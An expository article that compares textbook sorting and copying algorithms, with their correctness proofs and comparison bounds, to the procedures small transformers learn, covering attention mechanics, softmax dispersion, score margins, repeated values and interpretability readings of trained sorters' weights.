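# How learned list-manipulation procedures differ from textbook algorithms

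## Textbook sorting and copying, and the transformers compared with them

Sorting puts the items of a list in order, and copying reproduces the list item by item. Both are taught early in algorithms courses, and computer scientists have long had short programs for them, with proofs that the programs work. More recently, researchers have trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to do both tasks from examples alone, without being given the steps. The network starts with random numbers, which training adjusts to make correct answers more probable. After enough examples, it sorts or copies with high accuracy.

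Both textbook algorithms and learned procedures can sort a list. A *textbook algorithm* is a finite list of exact steps, with an argument that they give the right output for every allowed input of every length. A *learned procedure* is whatever computation a trained network carries out on a task using its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The examples below all use the list 10, 15, 4, 9 to make the two easier to compare.

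### What a textbook algorithm promises

The University of Washington's *Reference for Lecture 2*, a handout for an algorithms course, defines an algorithm as correct if it never runs into an error, all its loops end, and its output meets the specification. The specification for sorting is that, for every list, the output is a permutation of the input and is in order, as defined in Princeton University's *Selection Sort, With Specification and Proof of Correctness*, a text written for a proof-checking program.

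Testing cannot prove that an algorithm works for all lists, because there are infinitely many of them. The standard tool for proving it is an *invariant*, a statement that stays true at each step. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) traces the idea to the computer scientists Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare. It explains that one has to show that the set-up before the loop makes the statement true, and that any pass through the loop that starts with the statement true leaves it true. The statement is then still true when the loop stops, however many passes it made. A good invariant, combined with the condition that stopped the loop, implies the result one wanted to prove.

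An invariant does not prove that the loop stops. To prove that it does, one finds a whole number that shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero, such as the number of positions still to fill.

### Selection sort, step by step

Selection sort finds the smallest item, swaps it into first place, then does the same from the second place on. To find the smallest item it walks along the unsorted part and compares each item with the smallest one so far. On the list 10, 15, 4, 9 it runs like this:

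| Round | Comparisons | Smallest item left | Swap | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 and 4 | 4, 15, 10, 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 15 and 9 | 4, 9, 10, 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | none needed | 4, 9, 10, 15 |

That makes six comparisons. The list is already in order after the second round, but the program cannot detect this and makes the last comparison anyway.

The invariant is that after round *i*, the first *i* places hold the *i* smallest items in order. This is trivially true before the first round, when *i* is zero. Each round takes the smallest remaining item, which cannot be smaller than any item already placed, and puts it in the next place. After the last round, one item remains, and it must be the largest.

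The proof needs both halves of the invariant, that the first *i* places hold the right items and that those items are in order. The University of Washington handout, which sorts from largest to smallest, shows that order alone is not enough with the list 9, 8, 7, 1, 2, 10. The first three items are in decreasing order, but the next round swaps 10 into fourth place, so the first four are not. The weaker statement can therefore be true before a round and false after it.

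### Why swapping cannot lose an item

*Item preservation* is the property that the output is a rearrangement of the input. Furia and colleagues write it as perm(a, b), meaning that lists a and b have the same elements, each occurring the same number of times. Sorting requires this property as well as order, because a program that returned 1, 2, 3, 4 for every input would always produce an ordered list without sorting the input.

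*Correctness of Selection Sort* (Jeltsch, 2017) proves in two sentences that selection sort preserves the elements of a list. The procedure changes the data only by swapping, and a swap neither adds nor removes elements. The proof does not depend on the comparisons, so if a bug reversed half of them, the list would come out in the wrong order but still consist of 10, 15, 4 and 9.

Preservation is harder to guarantee in other methods, such as insertion sort, which takes one item at a time and shifts larger items to the right to make room for it. When it reaches the 4 in 10, 15, 4, 9, it sets the 4 aside and shifts the larger items, so the list becomes 10, 15, 15, 9 and then 10, 10, 15, 9, with no 4 in it. Furia and colleagues therefore use a weaker invariant inside the shifting loop, one that counts the item set aside, and recover the full property when the item goes back in. Preservation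 still holds at the end, but it depends on the program putting the right value back.

### Sorting with fewer comparisons, or none

Selection sort makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons on n items, which is 6 for four items and 45 for ten. Better methods make fewer, but any method that sorts by comparing items needs some minimum number in the worst case. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Linear-Time Sorting* (2011) derives this minimum by drawing an algorithm as a tree, where each comparison is a fork with two branches and each ending is one possible answer. With h comparisons there are at most 2^h endings. A list of n different items can arrive in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each order needs its own ending because it calls for a different rearrangement. So 2^h must be at least n!, and the worst case needs at least log2(n!) comparisons. Four items have 24 orders and log2(24) is about 4.6, so they need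 at least five comparisons, while ten items need at least 22. The minimum grows roughly as n log2(n), as does the number of comparisons in merge sort, which sorts two halves and merges them.

The lower bound applies only to methods that learn about items by comparing two at a time. If the items are whole numbers from a known range, counting sort can use each number as an address instead, without comparing any items. For values between 0 and 50, the program sets up 51 counters, all at zero. It reads 10, 15, 4, 9 and adds one to the counters with those numbers. Then it goes through the counters from 0 to 50 and writes each number as many times as its counter indicates, giving 4, 9, 10, 15. The time is proportional to n + k for n items and k possible values. With 51 possible values, this is wasteful for four items but very good for a million. Counting sort also needs extra space proportional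 to the range of values (College of Saint Rose, *Sorting by Counting*, 2013).

This simple form of counting sort discards the original items and writes new ones from the tallies. Item preservation still holds because the counting is exact. After any number of items, each counter equals the number of times its value has occurred so far. A single miscount would lose or add an item, which no mistake in a sequence of swaps can do.

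Rank sort uses counting in another way, placing each item by the number of items smaller than it. In 10, 15, 4, 9, nothing is smaller than 4, so it goes first. One item is smaller than 9, two are smaller than 10, and three are smaller than 15, which goes last. The version in the College of Saint Rose notes compares every pair once, so it makes six comparisons here, as many as selection sort. Unlike selection sort, it can find each item's rank without knowing any of the others. According to the lecture notes *Parallel Algorithms*, a computer with n processors can work out all the ranks at the same time.

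The code in those lecture notes fails on repeated values because it counts only strictly smaller items. On the list 4, 4, both items get rank zero and go in the first place, leaving the second empty. Prasad (2014), in *Sorting by Ranking*, gives the usual fix, which is to count the smaller items plus any equal items that occur earlier. Two equal items then get neighbouring places. Without this rule, the method correctly sorts only lists with no repeats, and its specification must include that restriction.

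### Copying with an index

Copying is a simple loop. For *i* from 1 to *n*, the algorithm writes the *i*-th item of the input into the *i*-th place of the output. The invariant is that after pass *i*, the first *i* places of the output match the input's. The proof has the same structure as the University of Washington handout's proof for adding up an array, and the loop terminates because the counter only goes up to *n*.

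This *index loop* steps a position counter through the list, whatever the items are. On 10, 15, 4, 9, the output grows to 10, then 10, 15, and so on. The loop runs the same way on 7, 7, 7, 7. Repeats cause no errors because the loop never uses the items' values to determine its current position.

### The transformer from nothing

A transformer takes a sequence of *tokens*, symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next one. In language models a token is usually a piece of a word, but in the sorting experiments each whole number is one token. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the entire computation as pseudocode.

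Every token has an index number, used only to select a column of a learned matrix. That column, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, is the token's *embedding*. A second matrix supplies a vector for each position in the sequence, which the network adds to the embedding of the token there. Without the position vectors, attention would treat the input as an unordered collection of tokens. A learned position matrix has a fixed number of columns, so it limits sequence length. Some transformers instead compute position vectors from a formula, which in theory works at any length.

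Next comes *attention*, the step that lets one position use information from others. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The query at the current position, multiplied number by number with the key at another position and summed, gives a single number. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, gives the *attention score*. A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights:

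weight of position j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The weights are positive and add up to one. The output of attention is the average of the value vectors under these weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, states the whole operation for all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

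Suppose a position assigns the scores 2, 0, −1 and 5 to the four items 10, 15, 4 and 9. The weights are then about 4.7%, 0.6%, 0.2% and 94.4%. Attention scores all four items in one step, whereas selection sort would go through them one by one. The resulting average is mostly the 9 but includes a little of the other three items. How much it includes of each depends on the *score margin*, the difference between the attention score of the right item and that of a rival. The margin between 9 and 10 is 3, so their weights differ by a factor of e³, about 20. With a margin of 0.5 the factor would be only 1.6, and the result would be a blend of the two. A textbook comparison gives an equally definite result however close the numbers are, so 9 is less than 10 just as it is less than 50.

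An *attention head* consists of one set of query, key and value matrices, plus an output matrix that converts the result back to the original vector length. A layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs to the vector already at each position. Most transformers then apply an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) to each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix and another softmax convert the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In transformers that generate text, a mask hides later positions, so each prediction can depend only on the tokens up to that point.

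One run through all the layers is a *forward pass*. To produce a list, the network makes a forward pass, a program appends the most probable token to the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. When the list is longer, selection sort runs its inner loop more times for each output item. The transformer can also score more items in a longer list, but it has the same number of layers for a list of four items as for a list of forty.

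The network writes each output item by choosing from its whole vocabulary, including tokens that were never in the input, rather than by swapping input items. Nothing in this process guarantees that the output keeps the same items as the input, and the network can fail to preserve them at any output item.

### How researchers set the task

A training example for sorting is a single sequence, such as "10 15 4 9 SEP 4 9 10 15", where SEP is a token separating the unsorted list from the sorted one. The network should predict 4 at SEP, 9 at the 4 that follows, then 10, then 15. The training program ignores predictions before SEP because the next item of a random list is unpredictable. The attention mask hides later tokens from each position, so one forward pass covers all the scored predictions, each based on the correct earlier answers. When the trained network runs on its own, it must rely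 on its own earlier answers, right or wrong. For copying, the second half repeats the first: "10 15 4 9 SEP 10 15 4 9".

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, use this format with lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. Their vocabulary has 52 tokens, which are those 51 numbers and SEP, and their basic model has one layer with two attention heads and no MLP. It trains on 150,000 of about 46 quadrillion possible lists (51 × 50 × … × 42), so memorizing answers would help little with new lists. Even for this tiny task, there are too many inputs to check one at a time. Since the numbers in a list never repeat, the training data contain no example of how to sort a list with two 9s.

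To the network, the 51 possible numbers are initially unrelated symbols. The token for 10 does not contain a 1 and a 0, and nothing in its initial random embedding places it nearer to 9 than to 50. Renaming every number consistently across all the examples would make learning no easier or harder. A textbook comparison sort is given the order of its items, which in the specification that Furia and colleagues use come from an ordered type with the operators < and ≤. The network has to learn that order from examples, for all 1,275 pairs of numbers, before it can sort anything.

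### Two tables in an attention head

If a network has learned the order, the order must be somewhere in its weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out a fairly direct way to look for it in small models. The paper describes an attention head as moving information from one position to another, and observes that where the head reads is separable from what it writes. Multiplying the right matrices together gives one table for where the head reads and another for what it writes.

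The *query-key table* is computed from the embedding, query and key matrices and has a row and a column for every token. The entry in row 4, column 9 is the attention score from a position holding 4 to a position holding 9, up to the division by √d. Only differences within a row matter much, because softmax compares the scores of different keys for the same query.

The *output-value table*, computed from the embedding, value, output and unembedding matrices, shows how much full attention to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The row for 9, for example, lists the effects of attending to a 9. If the large positive entries lie on the diagonal, the head copies, meaning that attending to a 9 makes 9 a more probable output.

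With 52 tokens, each table has 2,704 entries and fits in one picture. Elhage and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, for which a single table has some 2.5 billion entries. The tables come close to fully describing a head only in a model with a single attention layer and no MLP, and even then they leave out the position vectors and a rescaling step called layer normalization. From the second layer on, the vector at a position contains information from other positions, which a table indexed by single tokens doesn't capture.

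Splitting a head's work in this way limits what the head can do, as Elhage and colleagues illustrate with an example from language. A head that uses the word "keep" to promote both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Once the head attends to "keep", its effect on the output depends on that word and the amount of attention, and the word in between has no further effect. An ordinary program, by contrast, can test any combination of its variables before it acts.

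The restriction does little harm to sorting. After writing 4, the network must attend to 9 and copy it, and copying a 9 is the same operation whatever came before. The query-key table can therefore hold all the information about order, and Urdshals and Urdshals describe how trained sorters use it to search for the next larger value.

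## What theory says a fixed number of attention layers can do with a list

Attention only adds information to the vector at each position. It cannot swap two items, so a transformer has to sort by some other method. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) gives one such method in RASP, a small programming language the paper introduces, whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer.

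RASP's elementwise operations act on each position separately, as an MLP does. Its *select* operation compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that pass a test, such as "smaller than". Its *aggregate* operation then averages the marked items for each position. Together, select and aggregate make an idealized attention head, which gives equal weight to the marked items and none to the rest. The language has no loops that run longer for a longer input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

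### Sorting by counting

The RASP sorting program is rank sort, which places each item by the number of items smaller than it, with the usual rule for ties. One layer finds all the counts at once. In the next layer, each output place, numbered from zero, copies the item whose count matches its number. Like a textbook algorithm, the program has a short proof that it preserves every item. With the tie rule, each number from 0 to n − 1 occurs exactly once as a count, so each item is copied to exactly one place.

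Attention produces averages, and the number of items averaged can't be recovered from an average alone. To make counting possible, Weiss and colleagues put an extra token at the start of the list. Each item attends equally to that token and to the items smaller than itself. In the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the item 10 attends to three positions (the start token, 4 and 9), so the start token gets a weight of one third. An MLP can turn one third into 3 and subtract 1 to get 2, the number of items smaller than 10.

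In general, the start token's weight is 1/(count + 1), so the weights for large counts are very close together. Counts of 99 and 100 give weights of 1/100 and 1/101, which differ by only about 0.0001. RASP treats these weights as exact, but a real network has to tell them apart with limited precision.

RASP programs describe the flow of information but leave out the weights. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced a compiler that turns these programs into working transformers. In their compiled sorter, the first attention layer and MLP count, the second attention layer moves the items, and the second MLP does nothing. That program assumes a list without repeats. For lists with repeats, Lindner and colleagues add a small multiple of each item's position to its value, so that equal items differ slightly.

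The compiler lists every value that each variable could take, so it needs a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length before it can write any weights. Each compiled network therefore sorts lists only up to that maximum length, even though the RASP program sorts lists of any length.

### Scores instead of comparisons

Attention does not save work when sorting a list of ten items. Any comparison sort needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, and selection sort makes 45. An attention head that writes one sorted item at a time scores the ten unsorted items for each output, which makes 100 scores. It also scores the separator and its own earlier outputs, bringing the total to 155. Computing each score takes many multiplications and additions, while a comparison takes a single step.

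The minimum of log2(n!) comparisons doesn't apply to attention scores, just as it doesn't apply to counting sort. An attention score can take many values, while a comparison has only two outcomes, and the query-key table can store the order of every pair of numbers before the model receives a list. But like counting sort, this method works only for a known range of values. The table has no useful row for a token that never occurred in training, whereas a comparison sort can handle a new kind of item as soon as someone defines "less than" for it.

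Weiss and colleagues use the minimum number of comparisons needed to sort a list to argue that some transformers lose computational power because their heads score only about n log n pairs instead of all n². Their argument assumes an alphabet of any size, so it doesn't apply to a fixed vocabulary. Even with an unlimited alphabet, a minimum of about n log n operations rules out only heads that perform fewer.

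The clearer advantage of attention is depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. A *sorting network* is a fixed arrangement of comparators, each of which puts two items in order. Comparators working on separate pairs can run at the same time and form one layer. After one layer an output can depend on at most two inputs, after two layers on four, and after d layers on 2^d. The smallest item depends on the whole list, so a sorting network needs at least log2(n) layers, which rounds up to 4 for ten items and 10 for a thousand.

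The RASP program needs two attention layers in both cases, because a head can draw on every position at once. This layer count doesn't include the work inside each layer, where softmax has to add up n numbers. Adding them in pairs takes a computer about log2(n) rounds.

### What happens in parallel

In the RASP program, every position can attend to every other, and one forward pass fills all the output places. A language model instead produces one new token per forward pass. It can sort a list without repeats by *next-larger-value search*, which gives most attention to the smallest list item greater than the last output. One attention layer can do this if the embeddings are large enough, according to Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*.

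This is fairly close to selection sort, except that one round of scoring replaces the inner loop that scans for the smallest remaining item. The program that appends each token and reruns the network still acts as the outer loop over output positions, so ten items take ten forward passes.

### Attention spreads out on long lists

Softmax never gives an item a weight of exactly zero, so every item added to a list takes some attention away from the others. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this eventually weakens attention to every item, including the right one. Suppose that all the scores lie between a minimum m and a maximum M, however long the list. The weight of any item is exp(its score) divided by the sum of all n exponentials. The top of this fraction is at most exp(M), and the bottom is at least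 n × exp(m), so:

weight ≤ exp(M − m) / n

Swapping m and M gives the matching lower bound, exp(m − M) / n. Because the spread M − m is fixed, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a result called the *dispersion lemma*.

How soon it matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 over the model's heads and reached 14.78 in one. In a file that long, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give a single token at most about 7% of its attention, even if all the other tokens have the lowest possible score. A head with a spread of 14.78 can give it up to 99.8%.

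Veličković and colleagues show that the assumption of bounded scores always holds when the vocabulary is finite. Attention only averages vectors, and the other parts of the network are continuous functions, so the vectors stay within a bounded region at every layer, however many tokens there are. The proof requires the *temperature*, the number that divides all scores before softmax, to be above zero. At zero temperature, the highest score gets all the weight and the lemma no longer applies.

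Dispersion causes errors. For example, a single-head network might have to name the largest value in a list of one 50 and many 9s. If the list is long enough, the weight on the 50 is too small to register in the computer's arithmetic, so the network gives the same answer as it would for a list of 9s alone. That answer must be wrong for one of the two lists. Such a network therefore cannot be correct at every length, however it was trained, though its first error may come at a length nobody uses.

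Veličković and colleagues also trained a network with one attention head to predict the class of the highest-priority item in a set. During training, each set had 5 to 16 items, and each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The researchers then tested the network on larger sets, with ordinary softmax and with an adaptive version that lowers the temperature when attention is too spread out.

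| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 94.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

Guessing would get about 10%, so at 16,384 items the network does little better than guessing. Dispersion is probably not the only cause. The priorities always come from the same range, so they are closer together in larger sets. In a set of n items, the two highest priorities differ by 1/(n + 1) on average, or about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.001 for 1,024. A network that has learned the order only approximately may therefore give the highest score to the wrong item, and sharper attention would make that error worse. The small gains from adaptive temperature fit this explanation, as does the warning by Veličković and colleagues that setting the temperature to zero after training would reduce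 accuracy.

### How large the score margin has to be

The dispersion lemma concerns the whole range of scores, but for a particular choice what matters is the score margin between the right item and its rivals. Suppose the right item has score a, and n rivals all have the lower score b. The right item outweighs them together if exp(a) is greater than n × exp(b). Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the rule:

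a − b > log n

Gatmiry and colleagues derive the margin required to find the minimum of a list with repeats. It is 2.3 for ten rivals, 4.6 for a hundred and 6.9 for a thousand.

For example, given the list 10, 10, 4, 10, 9, 10, the output should have 9 after 4. Suppose 9 has a margin of 1.2 over each 10, and the other positions get negligible weight. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.3, 9 has 3.3 times the weight of a single 10. It would get 53% of the attention against three 10s, but it gets 45% against the four in this list. A head that copies in proportion to its attention then writes 10, and the 9 is missing from the output.

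The wrong answer comes first here only because all the rivals add weight to it. If four rivals with the same margin each supported a different answer, each of those answers would get about 14%, and 9 would still come first. The rule is therefore strictest for lists with repeats. It also matters when later layers need a clean copy of the right item and not just one that ranks first.

A clean copy needs a larger margin. A lemma in *Sessa* (2026), a paper on a new attention design, shows that the right item gets a weight of at least 1 − δ if its margin is at least log((n − 1)/δ), where n now counts all the items. For a weight of 99%, this margin is 6.8 in a list of ten items and 11.5 in a list of a thousand.

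In practice, rivals rarely all have the same score. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, generalize the margin rule to unequal scores. If N(t) is the number of items, including the top one, with scores within t of the highest, the scores have to be multiplied by a factor of the order of the largest value of log N(t) / t. When all the rivals are at the same distance g from the top score, this value is log n / g, as in the margin rule. When they are at distances g, 2g, 3g and so on, it is log 2 / g, which doesn't depend on the length of the list.

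Sorting without repeats can use evenly spaced scores like these. Suppose the score falls by c for each step up in value, and items no larger than the last output score far lower. Even if every larger number is in the list, the correct next item gets a weight of about 1 − exp(−c), which is 95% for c = 3. The dispersion lemma still holds, because longer lists of different numbers eventually need a larger vocabulary, which widens the spread of scores. With c = 3, the spread for the numbers 0 to 50 would already be about 150, roughly ten times the widest that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 2B.

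Some designers instead multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the input length n, so the scores are no longer bounded. In a simplified model, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find that log n is the critical rate. If the factor grows much more slowly, the tokens' vectors all collapse towards one direction, and if it grows much faster, the tokens stop exchanging information. Hayase and Karakida found that log n was not always the best choice. The language model Qwen-7B-Chat predicted texts beyond its training length best when the factor grew like (log n)² or a little faster, while a small GPT model trained from scratch learned a factor that grew roughly like the square root of log n. Any such factor can widen the margin between scores, but it cannot help if a wrong item has the highest score.

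### Why repeated values defeat a single layer

A sorting procedure that repeatedly searches for the next larger value turns the list 4, 4, 9 into 4, 9, skipping the second 4. In a write-up of sorting transformers they trained, Qi and Zhong explain that the next item may equal the last one written, so a search for strictly larger values misses it. Searching for values at least as large doesn't work either, because the procedure would write 4 forever.

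A different search rule won't solve this in a single attention layer without position information. Such a layer ignores the order of the tokens so far. Compare these two sequences, each partway through sorting:

- 4, 4, 4, 9, SEP, 4
- 4, 4, 9, SEP, 4, 4

Both sequences contain four 4s, one 9 and one SEP, and both end in 4. The layer therefore uses the same query and averages the same items, so its output at the last position is the same for both. But the first sequence should continue with 4 and the second with 9. No choice of weights can get both right, and adding an MLP after the attention layer doesn't help, because it receives the same vector in both cases.

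Gatmiry and colleagues state this limit for single layers in general, but the argument only works if the lists differ in length, as they do here (four and three items). If every list has ten items, the counts of each token so far always determine the next token, and a large enough MLP could in principle compute it.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, prove that a transformer of any depth, with neither position information nor a mask on the input, gives the same output for any two inputs that contain the same symbols in the same proportions. Such a transformer cannot distinguish 4, 9 from 4, 4, 9, 9, because doubling every count doubles both the numerator and the denominator of each softmax-weighted average.

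Position information removes the problem because the network can use it to compare the number of items it has already written with the number of input items no greater than the last value written. Language models can also solve the problem without position vectors, because their mask lets tokens after SEP attend to it but prevents tokens before it from doing so. A first layer can therefore mark which 4s are outputs, and a second can compare the outputs with the inputs.

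### Possible weights and trained weights

The RASP program and Tracr show that weights for sorting exist, at least up to a chosen length, and the two sequences above show that no such weights exist for some networks. An impossibility proof holds however the network is trained, but a construction is weaker evidence about trained networks, because training may never find those weights or may find others that sort equally well.

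Whether a task has a short program seems to help predict whether networks learn it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) compares tasks by whether they have a program in a restricted version of RASP. Sorting and copying lists without repeated items both have one, and networks got 96% of answers exactly right on these tasks when the lists were ten items longer than in training. They got 0% on copying lists with repeated items, which has no such program and is also the subject of a separate impossibility theorem.

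Success at a task does not reveal which program a network uses, though. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six transformers in RASP to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two count. They generated 100 variants of each transformer with different weights, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

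Weiss and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained networks to sort lists of up to 100 items from an alphabet of 100 symbols. Their RASP program for sorting uses two layers, and two-layer networks averaged 99.8% accuracy. But one-layer networks still averaged 99.0%, or 99.9% with a second head and larger embeddings. Attention in the one-layer networks was fairly uniform, and the researchers concluded that these networks had probably learned a form of counting sort. One head can count how often each symbol occurs, and the MLP at each position can then work out which symbol belongs there. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the RASP program's attention patterns, a two-layer network learned similar patterns and reached 99.0% accuracy.

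## Sorting procedures read from the weights of trained models

Even attention is only indirect evidence that a network counts. Researchers can examine a sorter with one attention layer and no MLP more directly, because they can read from its query-key and output-value tables how a head treats any pair of numbers. They have found two quite different sorting methods. In one, the network writes the list in order by looking for the next larger value. In the other, it works out each position in the sorted list separately.

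### Looking for the next larger value

In January 2023 Qi and Zhong trained three tiny sorting models, each with one attention head and about 15,000 weights. One sorts ten different numbers from 0 to 14 and writes them one at a time. In its query-key table, a position holding 4 gives hardly any attention to 4 or smaller numbers, and roughly the most attention to the smallest of the larger numbers. The largest entries in the output-value table lie on the diagonal, so the head copies what it attends to. Together, the two tables describe a search for the next larger number.

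Others found this search independently. Bagiński and Kolly described it in the same month in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (2023) and reported that it was clearest in models with one head. Later that year, Callum McDougall set a two-head sorter as a public puzzle and, according to Urdshals and Urdshals, found the same search in its tables. A sorting program extracted automatically in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) also favours numbers slightly larger than the current one.

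The search is a matter of degree, as the list 10, 15, 4, 9 shows. Suppose the head has just written 4 and gives negligible weight to anything that isn't larger. Suppose also that the score falls by 1.2 for each unit of value, a slope assumed for illustration rather than measured.

| Item | Score relative to 9 | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 10 | −1.2 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
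| 15 | −7.2 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |

The 9 gets the most attention, but the 10 gets almost a quarter of the total. If the list contained 14 instead of 10, the 9 would get 99.7%. The difficulty of a step therefore depends on how close the next two candidates are in value.

Attention can rank the wrong item first without causing an error. Gatmiry and colleagues saw this in sorters that rely on a single attention layer, although those sorters fail on lists of consecutive integers. In the two-head sorter, the output-value table makes up for some of these mistakes. Attending to a number raises that number's output score most, but also slightly raises the scores of numbers just below it and lowers those of numbers just above.

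Suppose, for example, that the 9 gets 45% of the attention and the 10 gets 55%. Suppose also that full attention to a number adds 10 to that number's output score, adds 3 to the score of the number below it and subtracts 3 from the score of the number above it. The 9 then scores 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 3 = 6.15 and the 10 scores 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 3 = 4.15, so the network correctly writes 9. The comparison between 9 and 10 is therefore split across more than one table, and someone who looked only at the attention would wrongly predict 10.

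### How the search differs from selection sort

The search outputs the items in the same order as selection sort. But selection sort keeps track of used items by swapping them into the sorted part of the list, while the attention head doesn't move or mark them. The 4 stays in the input, and the head skips it only because 4 is not larger than the last output.

The last output is therefore the head's only record of its progress. That is enough as long as every output is right, because no item used so far is then larger than the last one. But if the network writes 10 after 4, the skipped 9 is below the threshold and no later step will select it. The next output is 15, which leaves one place empty and no larger item to fill it. Urdshals and Urdshals leave the prediction after the last item out of training, so what their sorter would write there is unknown.

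Selection sort recovers better from the same mistake. After the first round the list is 4, 15, 10, 9. If the second round wrongly picks 10, the swap gives 4, 10, 15, 9, and the third round gives 4, 10, 9, 15. The result is out of order but still contains all four items.

### Testing every possible set

Qi and Zhong's sorter was correct on all 3,003 possible selections of ten different numbers from fifteen, which is about as good a test as possible for a network this small.

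The test still isn't quite a proof, even for this one task. It covered every set but not every order of each set. Each set can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, for a total of about 10.9 billion possible inputs. Qi and Zhong found that an item's place in the input has little effect on its score, so a failure in some untested order seems unlikely. A more serious limitation is that the test contained no new answers, because each set would have appeared about 1,700 times on average in the 5,000 training batches of 1,024 lists.

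When a list holds ten numbers out of fifteen, two neighbours in sorted order can be up to 6 apart. A position holding 0 should therefore give more attention to 6, which may be the next item, than to 0. The query-key table shows that the trained sorter gives more attention to 0. Only nine of the 3,003 sets contain a gap of 6. The network sorts all nine, but its largest loss (the training measure of error) came on one of them, the set 0, 6, 7 and so on up to 14. Qi and Zhong think the network most likely copes with these sets because it saw them all in training. If so, next-larger-value search describes how it sorts nearly every list, and it sorts the rest using something closer to memory.

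### Working out every place at once

Another of Qi and Zhong's sorters takes between one and ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats allowed. It has no mask, so every position can attend to the whole list, and it fills all the output positions in one forward pass. It can't search for the next larger value, because it has no previous output to start from.

Qi and Zhong propose a formula for what it does instead. Counting places from zero, and writing aᵢ for the items of the list, define

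fₖ(x) = sum of min(0, aᵢ − x) over all items + (k + 0.5)x

The item that belongs in place k is the x at which fₖ is highest. Each item contributes nothing until x passes its value, then lowers the function by 1 per unit. The last term raises the function by k + 0.5 per unit. Between x and x + 1, then, the function changes by k + 0.5 minus the number of items no larger than x. It rises while that number is k or less and falls once it reaches k + 1, which happens at the item for place k. The extra half prevents ties, because without it the function would be flat between one item and the next.

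Take Qi and Zhong's example, the list 3, 10 with k = 1, which asks for the second item:

| x | min(0, 3 − x) | min(0, 10 − x) | 1.5x | f₁(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | −6 | 0 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | −7 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| 11 | −8 | −1 | 16.5 | 7.5 |

The peak is correctly at 10. The procedure also handles repeated values correctly. For 4, 4, 9, both f₀ and f₁ peak at 4, so the sorted list includes the second 4, which a search for the next larger value would skip.

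The weights match this formula fairly well. In the output-value table, each number's row is a curve that peaks at that number and is made of roughly straight lines, with the same slopes in every row. The head attends nearly equally to all items from 0 to 8, so it adds their curves with nearly equal weight. The term (k + 0.5)x comes from the extra token at the start of the sequence. Attending to this token favours larger outputs, and the attention it gets relative to the numbers grows almost linearly with k.

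There are two exceptions. The head gives less attention to a 9 than to the other numbers, which does no harm because min(0, 9 − x) is zero for every x the network can output. For the first place only, the head gives more attention to small numbers, which looks more like a direct search for the minimum.

### Counting sort and quantiles

The textbook algorithm most similar to this procedure is counting sort. When the tallies are added up from the smallest value upwards, the item for place k is the first value at which the running total exceeds k. The fₖ procedure depends on the same total but never stores it; the total appears only in the difference between the output scores of neighbouring numbers.

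The learned procedure is more fragile than counting sort, in which a total of 10 is as reliable as a total of 1. In the formula, the right value scores at least 0.5 higher than its neighbours, however long the list is. But an attention head averages its inputs instead of adding them, so with ten items this lead shrinks to about a tenth of its size or less.

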